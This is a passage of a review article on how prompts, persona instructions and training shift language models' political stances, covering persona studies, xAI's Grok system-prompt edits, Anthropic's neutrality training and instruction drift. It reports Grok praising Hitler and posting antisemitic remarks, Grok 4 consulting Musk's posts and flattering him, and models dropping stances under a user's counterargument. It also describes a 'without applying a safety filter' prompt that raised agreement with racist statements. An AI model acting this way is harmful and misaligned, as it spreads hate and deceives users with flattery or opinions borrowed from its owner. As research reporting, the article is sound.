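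The choice of persona accounted for 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% of the variation on a scale from progress to tradition. Average differences between models accounted for less than 3% of either. Sakhawat and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, but they changed only the wording of the questionnaire and gave the models no political personas. Together, the results suggest that current models have fairly stable defaults that an operator can easily replace. The 88% and 93% are high partly because the researchers wrote the personas to cover the political range. But the figures would have been much lower if the models had not adopted the personas.

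Some of the movement came from models switching from "neutral" to a position. The models chose "neutral" for 38% of the statements by default, but only 2% under the radical left-wing persona. The default rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 82% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. A model that mostly answers "neutral" starts near the centre, whichever way it would lean if it had to take a side, so part of its apparent change of opinion is a change in how often it takes a side. The models also had to choose from five fixed labels, so they could not give qualified answers.

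More radical prompts did not always produce more radical answers. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most extreme left-wing persona than under the next milder one. Prompt length doesn't explain the overall effect. A politically neutral persona of 228 words moved DeepSeek's model by about 4 points on 100-point scales, while the radical personas moved it by 38.

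Arguments shift models' stated opinions much less than direct orders do. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them disputes in Asia, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. They changed only the question itself, by adding a short argument against the model's first answer, giving arguments for both sides, reversing the question or translating it. They never told a model which side to take.

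A single opposing argument reversed 45 of the 216 stances, or 21%. GPT-5, for example, first answered that demands for democracy had driven the Arab Spring, then denied it after a short counterargument. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, reversed its stance on 14 issues in this test and Grok-3-mini on one. Across all four methods, Mistral changed its stance on 19 of the 24 issues and Grok-3-mini on five. Mistral's total overstates how persuadable it is, because rewording the original question had already produced contradictory answers on nearly half the issues.

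In the seven models tested with translations, changing the language altered 24% of the stances, while the opposing argument altered 16%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because questions on some issues were translated into both sides' languages, giving them two chances to produce a change. Alali and colleagues suggest that a model asked a question in Turkish draws more on Turkish writing, which tends to support Turkey. If so, changing the language can matter as much as an argument because it gives the model a cue about the author.

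More than half of the stances (118 of 216) did not change in response to anything the researchers tried. No model changed its stance on whether Palestinians are oppressed or whether the 2017 blockade of Qatar was justified. A system prompt that ordered the model to defend the other side might still have changed those stances.

### Speaking as a member of a group

An instruction to speak for a group is harder to specify, because the model has to know what the group thinks about each question. Debevc and colleagues tested a persona for each corner of the political compass, in addition to the centrist persona. For each condition, they tried 300 combinations of wording, answer order and language, and counted how often the model's most likely answer went in the direction the persona required. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives results for the Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 27 billion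 weights.

| Persona | Economic answers, 4B | Economic answers, 27B | Social answers, 4B | Social answers, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 57% | 84% | 63% | 94% |
| Libertarian right | 53% | 85% | 56% | 70% |
| Authoritarian left | 58% | 89% | 48% | 53% |
| Authoritarian right | 50% | 77% | 53% | 81% |

The smallest Gemma, with 1 billion weights, scored 50% throughout, so the personas had no detectable effect on the direction of its answers. The larger models' scores could move almost the whole length of the scale. On a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), Gemma 3 12B had a default economic score of −2.73, which moved to −7.42 with a Marxist persona and 6.94 with a laissez-faire one. Detailed personas pushed the larger models further than short labels did, but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion weights.

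Larger models therefore tend to have a clearer default lean and to move further from it when instructed. Small models' low scores on political tests may reflect a poor grasp of the questions more than political moderation. Debevc and colleagues had only four sizes in each family, so they treat the link with size as a pattern in these models rather than a general law.

In *STEER-BENCH*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can answer questions as real communities would. They chose 30 pairs of Reddit forums with contrasting outlooks, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree, and collected their posts and comments from 2024. They used GPT-4o to write 5,552 multiple-choice questions from samples of the comments and to predict each community's answers. They then asked 13 models to answer for one community at a time. Each prompt began with the forum's name, 12 examples of how its members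 answer questions, or both.

The best models matched the community's answer about 65% of the time. Most models did best with examples on the same topic, either alone or together with the forum's name, but Claude did best with the name alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that Claude may have learned more about individual forums in pretraining. The other models' results resemble those of *PICLe*, where examples also worked better than a name alone.

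The advantage of examples may be smaller than it looks, because an example could reveal the answer to a test question. GPT-4o wrote both from the same samples of comments. Performance also varied widely by subject. The models generally did better on disputes with clear camps, including those about diet and religion, than on matters of taste such as music. On abortion, Qwen 2.5 32B matched the communities 81% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B only 28%.

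Chen and colleagues compare the 65% with 81% for humans, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure appears to come from a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which measures agreement beyond chance. If two answers are equally common, a kappa that high means about 91% raw agreement. The human judges also chose between only two answers, while the paper's example of a model's task has at least three. The models probably do worse than people who know these forums, but how much worse is uncertain.

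In a smaller comparison, most models did better with examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning on the community's answers. Qwen 2.5 14B, for instance, scored 60.7% with examples and 56.5% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is thus not always more effective than prompting, at least with a few hundred training examples per community.

### Comparing the size of the shifts

Four of the studies measured how far apart the same model's scores were under two opposing instructions. Dividing each distance by the length of its scale makes the results easier to compare, though the studies didn't all measure the same thing.

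| Study | Opposing instructions | Distance between the results | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samway and colleagues | Defend individual rights or government authority (system prompt) | 3.10 of 4 points, average of 11 models | 78% |
| Bućan and colleagues | Radical economic left or right (system prompt) | 81 of 100 points, average of seven models | 81% |
| Debevc and colleagues | Marxist or laissez-faire (before the question) | 14.4 of 20 points, Gemma 3 12B | 72% |
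| Miehling and colleagues | One statement for or against a political view (system prompt) | 0.67 for Llama 3 8B, 0.15 for Granite 13B | 67% and 15% |

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake. The first two describe groups of models, while the others describe single models, one of them chosen because its shift was so large. The instructions range from one sentence to a page, and only Samway and colleagues let the models answer freely. The table also doesn't show whether a system prompt works better than an instruction beside the question, because no study tested the same text in both places.

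The results show that instructions can change a model's political defaults. A capable model given a clear role will usually cross most of the scale. Requests for neutrality have a less certain effect. Readers notice the difference, but one model's answers became milder under the centrist persona while staying nearly as left-leaning. The mixture account would explain why clear roles have a more reliable effect than requests for neutrality if the training text contains many writers with clear political views but few without a lean on any subject.

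### Why models move further in some directions

Bućan and colleagues attribute the uneven movement mainly to the models' starting positions. Six of the seven began on the economic left, so they had further to move under a right-wing persona. The radical right-wing persona moved the models by 52 points on average and the left-wing one by 38. Yet the models finished closer to the intended end of the economic scale under the left-wing persona (8 points away) than under the right-wing one (11 points away). Whether models seem to follow right-wing or left-wing instructions more readily therefore depends on whether a study measures how far they moved or where they finished.

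Starting position only partly explains how far the models moved. The questionnaire also has a scale from authority (0) to liberty (100), on which the models began at about 56. The radical authoritarian persona moved them 50 points down, which is 89% of the distance available in that direction. The radical libertarian persona moved them 29 points up, or 67% of the distance available. The libertarian persona may have been less effective because of its wording, or because even committed libertarians answer some of the statements moderately.

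A shortage of suitable training text could explain why some combinations of views are hard to produce. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues asked models to take an economic and a social position at once. All seven came 6 to 13 points closer to the requested positions when the combination was familiar (left-wing and progressive, or right-wing and traditional) than when it was left-wing and traditional or right-wing and progressive. In another test, the personas described only economics and government, but the authoritarian right-wing persona still moved every model to the traditional side of the social scale.

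The mixture account predicts this if most right-wing authoritarians in the corpus are also traditionalists. Miehling and colleagues cite earlier work in which models had more trouble with personas that combined statistically unlikely traits. But none of these studies counted how often the combinations occur in training text, which weakens this explanation. The questionnaire could also link the positions if the same statements count toward more than one scale.

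The authoritarian left was the hardest persona for models to adopt in Debevc and colleagues' experiments. Under that persona, the larger models moved left on economics but gave authoritarian answers to social statements only about half the time, no better than chance. This may be because training data contains little authoritarian-left text, or because the political compass test misclassifies some answers. Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority on the grounds of socialist equality and class solidarity. The test counts that answer as libertarian, although an authoritarian communist could well give it, so the score may understate how well the model played the role.

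Post-training could also make a model resist certain roles. Debevc and colleagues found refusals in only about 0.04% of models' explanations of their social answers as authoritarian leftists, so open refusal is not the main cause. When Bućan and colleagues explicitly allowed DeepSeek's model to refuse, it refused 1.2% of the statements. But a model can resist without refusing, by answering in character on most subjects and reverting to its default on sensitive ones.

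In one variation, Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". This seems to have made the models more willing to agree with any statement they were given, rather than revealing resistance from safety training. All 12 versions tested in a chat format became more authoritarian on the social scale, and agreement with the statement about racial superiority rose by 1.3 steps on a four-step scale. But agreement with a statement about astrology rose by 1.2 steps, and safety training is unlikely to have been holding that back.

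Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in the human rights scenarios is the best evidence that post-training can make models resist prompts. It kept rejecting restrictions under a prompt that brought Gemma 3 27B close to full endorsement, and it was less steerable in English than in Romanian or Chinese, the reverse of the average pattern. Samway and colleagues suggest that its safety training was most extensive in English and carried over only partly to other languages. A shortage of English text in favour of government authority is a much less likely explanation, since other models readily adopted that position. The resistance may also be specific to the subject, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, moved about as far as the average model when Bućan and colleagues gave it political personas.

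## How Grok and Claude were instructed on politics

Researchers choose persona prompts that should produce a large shift, while companies that run public chatbots usually want something harder to put into words, such as a model that relies less on the press or treats both parties alike. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Anthropic have both published much of the wording they use for this. xAI also changed its wording so often in 2025 that outsiders could compare the results of different versions.

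### Changes to Grok's system prompt

Grok answers questions in its own apps and replies publicly on X, Musk's social network. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, users there often ask it to settle their arguments.

In February 2025 users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt instructing the model to ignore any source saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said that the company removed the line once people pointed it out and that Musk had not been involved. On May 14 an xAI employee added an unauthorised passage about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok began raising the subject with people who had not asked about it. xAI deleted the passage and, according to TechCentral, promised to publish its system prompts from then on.

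Each of these edits covered a single subject and immediately changed Grok's answers on it. That summer, xAI turned to the different task of changing the model's general political lean. In June, a user complained that Grok had described right-wing violence in the United States as more deadly, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused the model of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

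On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". PolitiFact dates the new instructions to that holiday weekend. In them, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, "as long as they are well substantiated". In the May version, xAI had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authorities and media (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Soon after the July changes, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", cited the conservative Heritage Foundation and recommended "needed reforms like Project 2025".

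On July 8 Grok's public account praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction about politically incorrect claims. On July 11 the company told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. On July 15 it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

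Some changes followed Musk's complaints closely. When Grok called misinformation and disinformation the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern Musk has often raised, according to WUSF (2025), a Florida radio station.

### What caused the posts of July 8

xAI's explanation was that the prompt was at fault. In a statement on the @grok account, which Willison (2025) reproduced, the company described experiments in which it removed parts of the instructions to find the lines responsible. It blamed three:

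- a line telling Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct",
- an instruction to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply, and
- an instruction to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

xAI said these lines led Grok to repeat whatever views were already in a thread, including hate speech. The company traced them to outdated code that ran for 16 hours and was independent of the language model. In remarks reported by PC Gamer, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". He later blamed "a system prompt regression".

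In *Grok 4*, Willison at first suspected the two instructions from the July 4 weekend. After xAI's statement, he noted that the lines the company blamed were not in the prompts it had published, so anyone relying on those prompts would have examined the wrong text.

Others doubted that a prompt alone could do this. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who called it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, because a small change to the prompt doesn't push other models into racism. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, the journalist Max Read also thought that editing a prompt is generally not enough to change a chatbot's whole personality. He mentions speculation that xAI had trained the model on posts from X that Musk had asked for in June. The American Prospect (2025) reported that experts suspected extra fine-tuning, a changed prompt or both.

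The two explanations are compatible. A base model tends to continue hostile text with more hostile text, as Gehman and colleagues found, and post-training suppresses that tendency in an assistant. An instruction to match the tone of a thread can bring it back. Whether it does depends on how firmly post-training suppressed the tendency, so the same three lines might have had little effect on another company's model. Users reported that Grok behaved normally in its private chat tab, which suggests that the public account's prompt and the surrounding posts were necessary. xAI did not publish the results of its experiments, so outsiders can't tell whether the prompt and posts were sufficient.

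The mixture account gives another reason to be wary of the phrase "politically incorrect", which a model treats as a clue about who is writing. Many people who describe their own views that way online write ordinary conservative opinions, but others write racist abuse, and the 4chan board in the experiment on hostile text is called Politically Incorrect. An operator who uses the phrase to get ordinary conservative opinions may also get some racist abuse. Nobody has tested this explanation on Grok.

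### How Grok 4 came to consult Musk's posts

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, and users soon noticed a political habit that no instruction had asked for. When Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches for questions on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none when someone asked about the best type of mango. The system prompt actually told Grok to look for sources representing all parties.

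Willison's explanation was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and had inferred that Musk's opinion mattered. xAI confirmed the main part of this in a statement, quoted in Willison (2025), that when Grok is asked what it thinks, it reasons that an AI has no opinion and then looks for what xAI or Musk has said. Changing the question from whom "you" support to whom "one" should support produced a longer answer with arguments for both sides.

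According to the same statement, "MechaHitler" appeared later because Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the meme about its predecessor. If a chatbot can search the web, text it was never trained on can therefore affect its answers.

xAI added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A version of the Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) also told the model to reject vulgar posts by earlier versions of Grok if it came across them. The same prompt allowed it to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and look for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. A developer's note in the July 13 prompt described these instructions as temporary, since "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

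### Old prompts, same questions

The New York Times measured the overall effect of xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*. Its reporters used Grok's programming interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They placed xAI's old system prompts before the questions, one at a time, to recreate the chatbot as it had been on different dates.

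One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the May 16 prompt, but under the July 6 prompt it answered that data and analysis linked the left to more violent incidents.

By July 11, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData quotes. The Times took the leftward movement as a sign that Musk may be limited in how far he can alter Grok's behaviour.

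The reporters also tested a business version of Grok, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions. The Decoder describes its answers as much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. But other audits have found that ChatGPT leans left, so answers similar to ChatGPT's may not be neutral.

Replaying the prompts rules out most other explanations for the changes, because the reporters left out the news, the users and the posts around each question. That leaves the effect of the wording, as long as the model behind the interface stayed the same. It may not have, because xAI released Grok 4 two days before the last date in the comparison. Each new prompt also changed several lines at once, so the test can't show which line changed which answer. And because the test left out the threads on X, it provides little evidence about the posts of July 8.

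The net shift may also have been small. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, which fits the published description, the difference is seven questions. A split at least that uneven would occur about 31% of the time if each of the 35 answers were equally likely to move either way. The Times examined thousands of answers, so it probably repeated each question enough to make the individual shifts reliable. The division by subject is also less likely to be due to chance than the overall count.

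That division may come from the instructions. The reported lines told Grok to distrust the media, think independently and not fear giving offence, but none told it to be conservative. Libertarians often write that way, and they are likely to be on the right about taxes and on the left about abortion. If the model inferred from the prompt that its author was a libertarian, its answers would have shifted in both directions, as they did. This is only a conjecture, but the leftward shifts aren't necessarily a sign of resistance.

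### Musk's claim about the training text

Musk has blamed web text for Grok's politics since Grok launched. In December 2023 he wrote that the internet it was trained on is "overrun with woke nonsense" and promised that Grok would get better, according to Musk Watch. In June 2025 he proposed that xAI use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He wrote that any model trained on uncorrected data had "far too much garbage" in it, in posts quoted in Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). He also asked X users to supply "divisive facts" for the training, by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true.

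The corpus counts and base models' free writing reasonably support the first part of the claim, that web text leans left and models pick this up. The business version of Grok also fits the idea that models trained on similar text end up with similar politics. But Grok could also have copied some of its opinions from ChatGPT. Musk acknowledged in 2026 that xAI had partly distilled Grok from OpenAI's models, which means training it on their output.

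An xAI worker told Business Insider that the company seemed to be "training the MAGA version of ChatGPT", a remark quoted by the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee. If xAI was already rewarding conservative answers in post-training, and Grok without its system prompt still resembled its competitors, then the effort was weak or failed.

The second part of the claim, that the remedy has to be new training text, is much less convincing. xAI's prompts moved more than half of the answers to the right without naming a side. Bućan and colleagues found that prompts that name a side can move current models, including Grok 4.3, across most of the economic scale. xAI could probably have made Grok consistently right-wing in July 2025 by instructing it to be. Instead, it asked for a "truth-seeking" model that would substantiate its claims, and hoped that the conclusions would be more conservative. A model that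 follows those instructions well will still give answers Musk dislikes whenever the sources it relies on support them.

If a prompt isn't enough, a company can fine-tune the finished chatbot, as Rozado did to make RightWingGPT. Fine-tuning costs far less than rewriting a corpus.

The plan also has a logical problem, because Grok was supposed to do the rewriting. If Grok's output has the political lean of web text, the rewritten text will have it too, unless instructions or post-training have already removed it. If they can remove it from billions of rewritten documents, they can also remove it from answers to users without any rewriting.

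Musk has a better case on reliability. A prompt that names a political side makes the model play a character, but xAI wanted default behavior that would hold up against hostile users. The week of July 8 showed how little control xAI had over that default. Its note about fixing the underlying model suggests that its engineers also saw the prompt as a stopgap, although the note was about Grok searching for Musk's opinions, not its political lean.

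### Later versions of Grok and Grokipedia

Grok 4 appeared less than a month after Musk announced the plan, too soon for xAI to have rewritten a corpus of any size. The public record doesn't show whether xAI trained a later model on one. The closest thing to such a corpus is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Grok wrote some of the articles, and others came from Wikipedia with or without changes.

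*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares Grokipedia with Wikipedia. In its opening example, both report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law in 2019 banning abortion once doctors can detect cardiac activity. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier for political text gave a probability of 0.9999996 that the author of that sentence supports conservatives, compared with 0.000005 for Wikipedia's. The phrase is a fair description of DeWine, and the gap shows how sensitive the classifier is to it rather than how biased the article is. Still, the example shows that a model can turn neutral text into text that a political classifier places on one side.

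AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. Pages that Grok wrote are now part of the web, so developers who collect new crawls may train on them whether or not xAI does.

Three years after Musk first promised to change Grok's politics, its later models are more politically distinctive but not consistently conservative. In November 2025, users found that Grok 4.1 praised Musk extravagantly, in one case as "the world's top human". Yet in the 2026 audits, Grok still gave more purely left-leaning answers than purely right-leaning ones to American questions, though its answers to Swedish questions differed from those of the other models.

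### Anthropic's instructions and character training

Anthropic both trains and instructs Claude to be politically neutral. The system prompt for the Claude apps tells the model to avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where people disagree about facts or morals. If a user asks for the best case for a viewpoint, Claude should usually be able to make one that the viewpoint's supporters would recognise as their own.

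The second method is character training, in which Anthropic writes first-person descriptions of traits and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit them. It has used traits about politics since early 2024. One describes answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another describes giving information about subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides, and a third describes respecting both traditional and progressive values. This training still affects Claude when developers use it without the app's prompt, but they may configure it to express their own views instead of staying neutral.

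To measure the result, Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same subject from opposing sides, such as one to argue for the Democrats' health policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well supported. If one side gets three full paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the score is low. The test has 1,350 pairs, covering nine kinds of task on each of 150 topics. Anthropic published these scores in November 2025:

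| Model | Ran with a system prompt | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

The differences among the top four mean little, because judges don't always agree about even-handedness. GPT-5 and Claude disagreed on 8% of the pairs when judging the same answers, and two human judges in a similar exercise disagreed on 15%. The gap between those four and Llama 4 is much too large for such disagreement to explain.

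Grok could score 96% despite the events of July because the test measures whether a model helps both sides equally well, and a model can do that while leaning one way when asked for its own view. A chatbot that writes excellent speeches for both parties and then recommends one of them would score well on most of the tasks. The evaluation includes some questions about the model's opinion, but many of the tasks ask for an argument, an essay or a story. It also uses single short requests and focuses on American politics.

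These scores can't show how much of Claude's even-handedness comes from its prompt. Of the models tested with a system prompt, one had the second-highest score and another had the lowest, while the two tested without one scored 97% and 89%. Anthropic says the prompt makes a substantial difference but gives no figures for the same model with and without it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) also gives only one score per model, 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says that training builds neutrality into the model and the prompt reinforces it. To check that, it would have to run the 1,350 pairs on one Claude model four times, with both the character training and the prompt, with each alone, and with neither.

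The better independent evidence is an experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which readers saw less slant in models' answers when the models were simply asked to be neutral. This supports Anthropic's view that a prompt helps, but the experiment measured how people perceive an answer, not how evenly a model treats two opposing requests.

### The US executive order on neutrality

On July 23, 2025, in the same month as Grok's antisemitic posts, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user has prompted those judgements or can readily find out about them.

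Under the order, a vendor can comply by being open about a model's ideological judgements, which it can do by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A company could therefore give a model political instructions and still comply by publishing them. Agencies should avoid requiring vendors to disclose the model's weights where practicable.

Relying on published prompts has two weaknesses. xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts in July 2025, but the lines it later blamed were not among them. A system prompt also does not show leanings that come from the corpus or post-training. The character traits Anthropic trains into Claude, for instance, would not appear in it, although specifications and evaluations could cover them.

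In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for carrying out the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The rules cover only what the government buys, so companies can still instruct their public chatbots as they like.

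## What instructions leave in place, and what changes the model itself

A published system prompt shows what a company has told its model. Because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the model can follow a neutral prompt and still keep the leaning the company wanted to remove. That leaning may return when a question is indirect, a conversation runs long, or a user pushes against the prompt.

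### Neutral answers and stereotyped choices

Researchers have studied this gap most closely with social stereotypes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that GPT-4 passed the usual tests of bias. For example, when a question about two people lacked the information to answer it, GPT-4 chose "not enough info" 98% of the time instead of guessing from a stereotype.

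They then gave GPT-4 and seven other post-trained models a less obvious test, adapted from one that psychologists use on people. The prompt contains two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half of them about home and half about work. The model has to write one of the names after each word. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), defines the score, which for this example is

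bias = (share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype on every word, 0 means no pattern, and −1 means it reversed the stereotype on every word. In one run, GPT-4 had to assign school subjects to "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it gave to "girl" were humanities and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, for a score of 0.43. In another run, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

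Across the eight models, bias was significant for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. Bai and colleagues also had the models write short profiles of two people and assign each person one of two roles. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary job and the white candidate for an executive job. The models refused to make about 20% of these decisions but refused none of the word lists, which suggests that post-training had taught them to recognise some kinds of discrimination but not others.

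The word test overstates the problem in places, because "black" and "dark" have meanings unrelated to race, many of them negative. The hiring decisions are harder to dismiss. A bigger limitation is that nobody had given the models a system prompt about fairness, so their neutral answers came from post-training. The experiment shows that a model can pass direct questions and fail indirect ones, but not how much an instruction would help.

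Letting a model reason before it answers greatly reduces implicit social bias in some models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on newer models, using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias before.

| Model | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
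| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI comparison uses two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of that drop. For Claude, Apsel and Jones changed only a setting, and the bias fell by about 70%.

They also tested neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative ones. "Cause" often appears near "damage", and "restore" near "peace". Reasoning did not reduce these associations. If it had stopped the model from relying on word statistics, both kinds of association should have weakened. A likelier explanation is that some models, given time, detect that the task involves a stereotype and correct for it. That fits an example in *Could you be wrong* (2025), where ChatGPT produced biased associations, then pointed out the bias when asked in a follow-up message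 whether it could be wrong.

So the association seems to survive, and ordinary text is enough to create it. Apsel and Jones point out that much simpler programs that learn only which words occur near each other show similar associations after training on standard text. Larger models may absorb more of them. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, which used the same kind of test in medicine, reports an average score of 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B.

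None of these studies covered party politics. The nearest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues, who trained small partisan models and found that they differed in what they flagged as hate speech, even though the task didn't ask for their opinions. An operator who tests a neutral prompt only by asking the chatbot about taxes could miss a political lean in how it sorts, summarises or recommends.

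### Instructions that fade

Most of the experiments on political instructions measured only the first answer. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether models keep following instructions as a conversation continues. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt, such as an order to reply in French. At each round they swapped the latest message for a test question, and a short program checked whether the answer still obeyed the prompt. Averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, obedience fell significantly within the eight rounds. The models also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which they could only infer from its replies.

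Li and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it writes the next one. In each attention head these weights add up to one, so the share that goes to the system prompt is

π(t) = sum of the weights on the system prompt's tokens when the model writes token t

In a smaller Llama 2 model, this share stayed roughly level within a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. That shows only that the two declines happen together, but artificially raising the share did make the model follow its instructions more closely. It also gave a better trade-off with general performance than repeating the system prompt before each user message.

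Models newer than Llama 2 have the same problem over longer conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, system messages that assigned them fictional characters such as Michael Scott, the boss in a television comedy. The conversations ran for more than 100 rounds, longer than almost any real one, but the researchers also tested the models at intermediate points. All the conversations fitted easily within what the models can read at once.

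The characters steadily faded into the default assistant. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the default model's had dropped by 41%. Characters faded less in larger models, but still significantly. They faded faster when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when users interviewed the character about itself. The mixture account would predict this, since every ordinary answer about a recipe is further evidence that the speaker is an ordinary assistant.

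A model's trained manner can also drift during a conversation. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) stopped a real programming session of 1,242 user turns at various points and asked 23 models unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. Many current models say in a fresh chat that they have no preferences, but they were more likely to name a favourite after the programming session. On a 0-to-3 scale of how closely answers kept to the usual assistant style, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after meaningless filler of the same length. The drift had often appeared by the first point measured and did not keep growing.

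By contrast, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that coding conversations stayed stable while conversations about philosophy and therapy drifted. It tested older open models and measured their internal activity instead of their answers, which may explain why its result differs.

This kind of drift seems easy to reverse. Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed it the right sort of answer. This restored the usual style in nearly all the models they tried. Placebo messages also helped somewhat, so part of the benefit may come from the interruption itself.

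These experiments concern characters and manner, not politics. But declining to share a political opinion is similar to declining to name a favourite language, so a chatbot that seems neutral in a one-question audit might become less neutral over a long conversation. An operator could guard against that by repeating the instruction periodically.

### Users who argue back

A system prompt also has to work when the user wants something else. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) gave four models the 62 political compass statements and added an argument for or against each one. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the models' average answers were higher with a supporting argument than with an opposing one. The difference ranged from 0.50 points (Llama 3.2) to 1.43 points (Cohere's Command R), or 13% to 36% of the scale. The arguments easily changed answers about whether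 punishment matters more than rehabilitation but barely changed answers about racial superiority.

Kaur's system prompt only told the models to answer, however controversial the topic, so it gave them no position for the user to argue against. Fu and colleagues came closer to testing a conflict between system prompt and user. They found that a political persona in the system prompt made little difference to how far users could shift the models' views.

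Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models to rank an operator's instructions above a user's. That ranking may not help much here, because a user who argues for a tax cut has not given an order that contradicts the system prompt. The model can adopt the user's view without violating the ranking. None of these experiments tested how often a model keeps following a neutral system prompt when a user directly orders a partisan answer.

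A model's training can also override a prompt, as when Claude Sonnet 4 kept rejecting limits on human rights despite the prompt it was given. For the operator, the instruction failed, although many people would welcome that result.

### Instructions that bring extra traits

Some instructions have unintended effects. Under the mixture account, a prompt that raises the share of one kind of author also makes that author's other habits more likely. Suppose 50% of the people who write in a certain blunt style are insulting, compared with 10% of everyone else. If a prompt for bluntness raises the blunt authors' share from 5% to 90%, the chance of an insult rises from 12% to 46%, even though nothing in the prompt is about insults. This may have happened when xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

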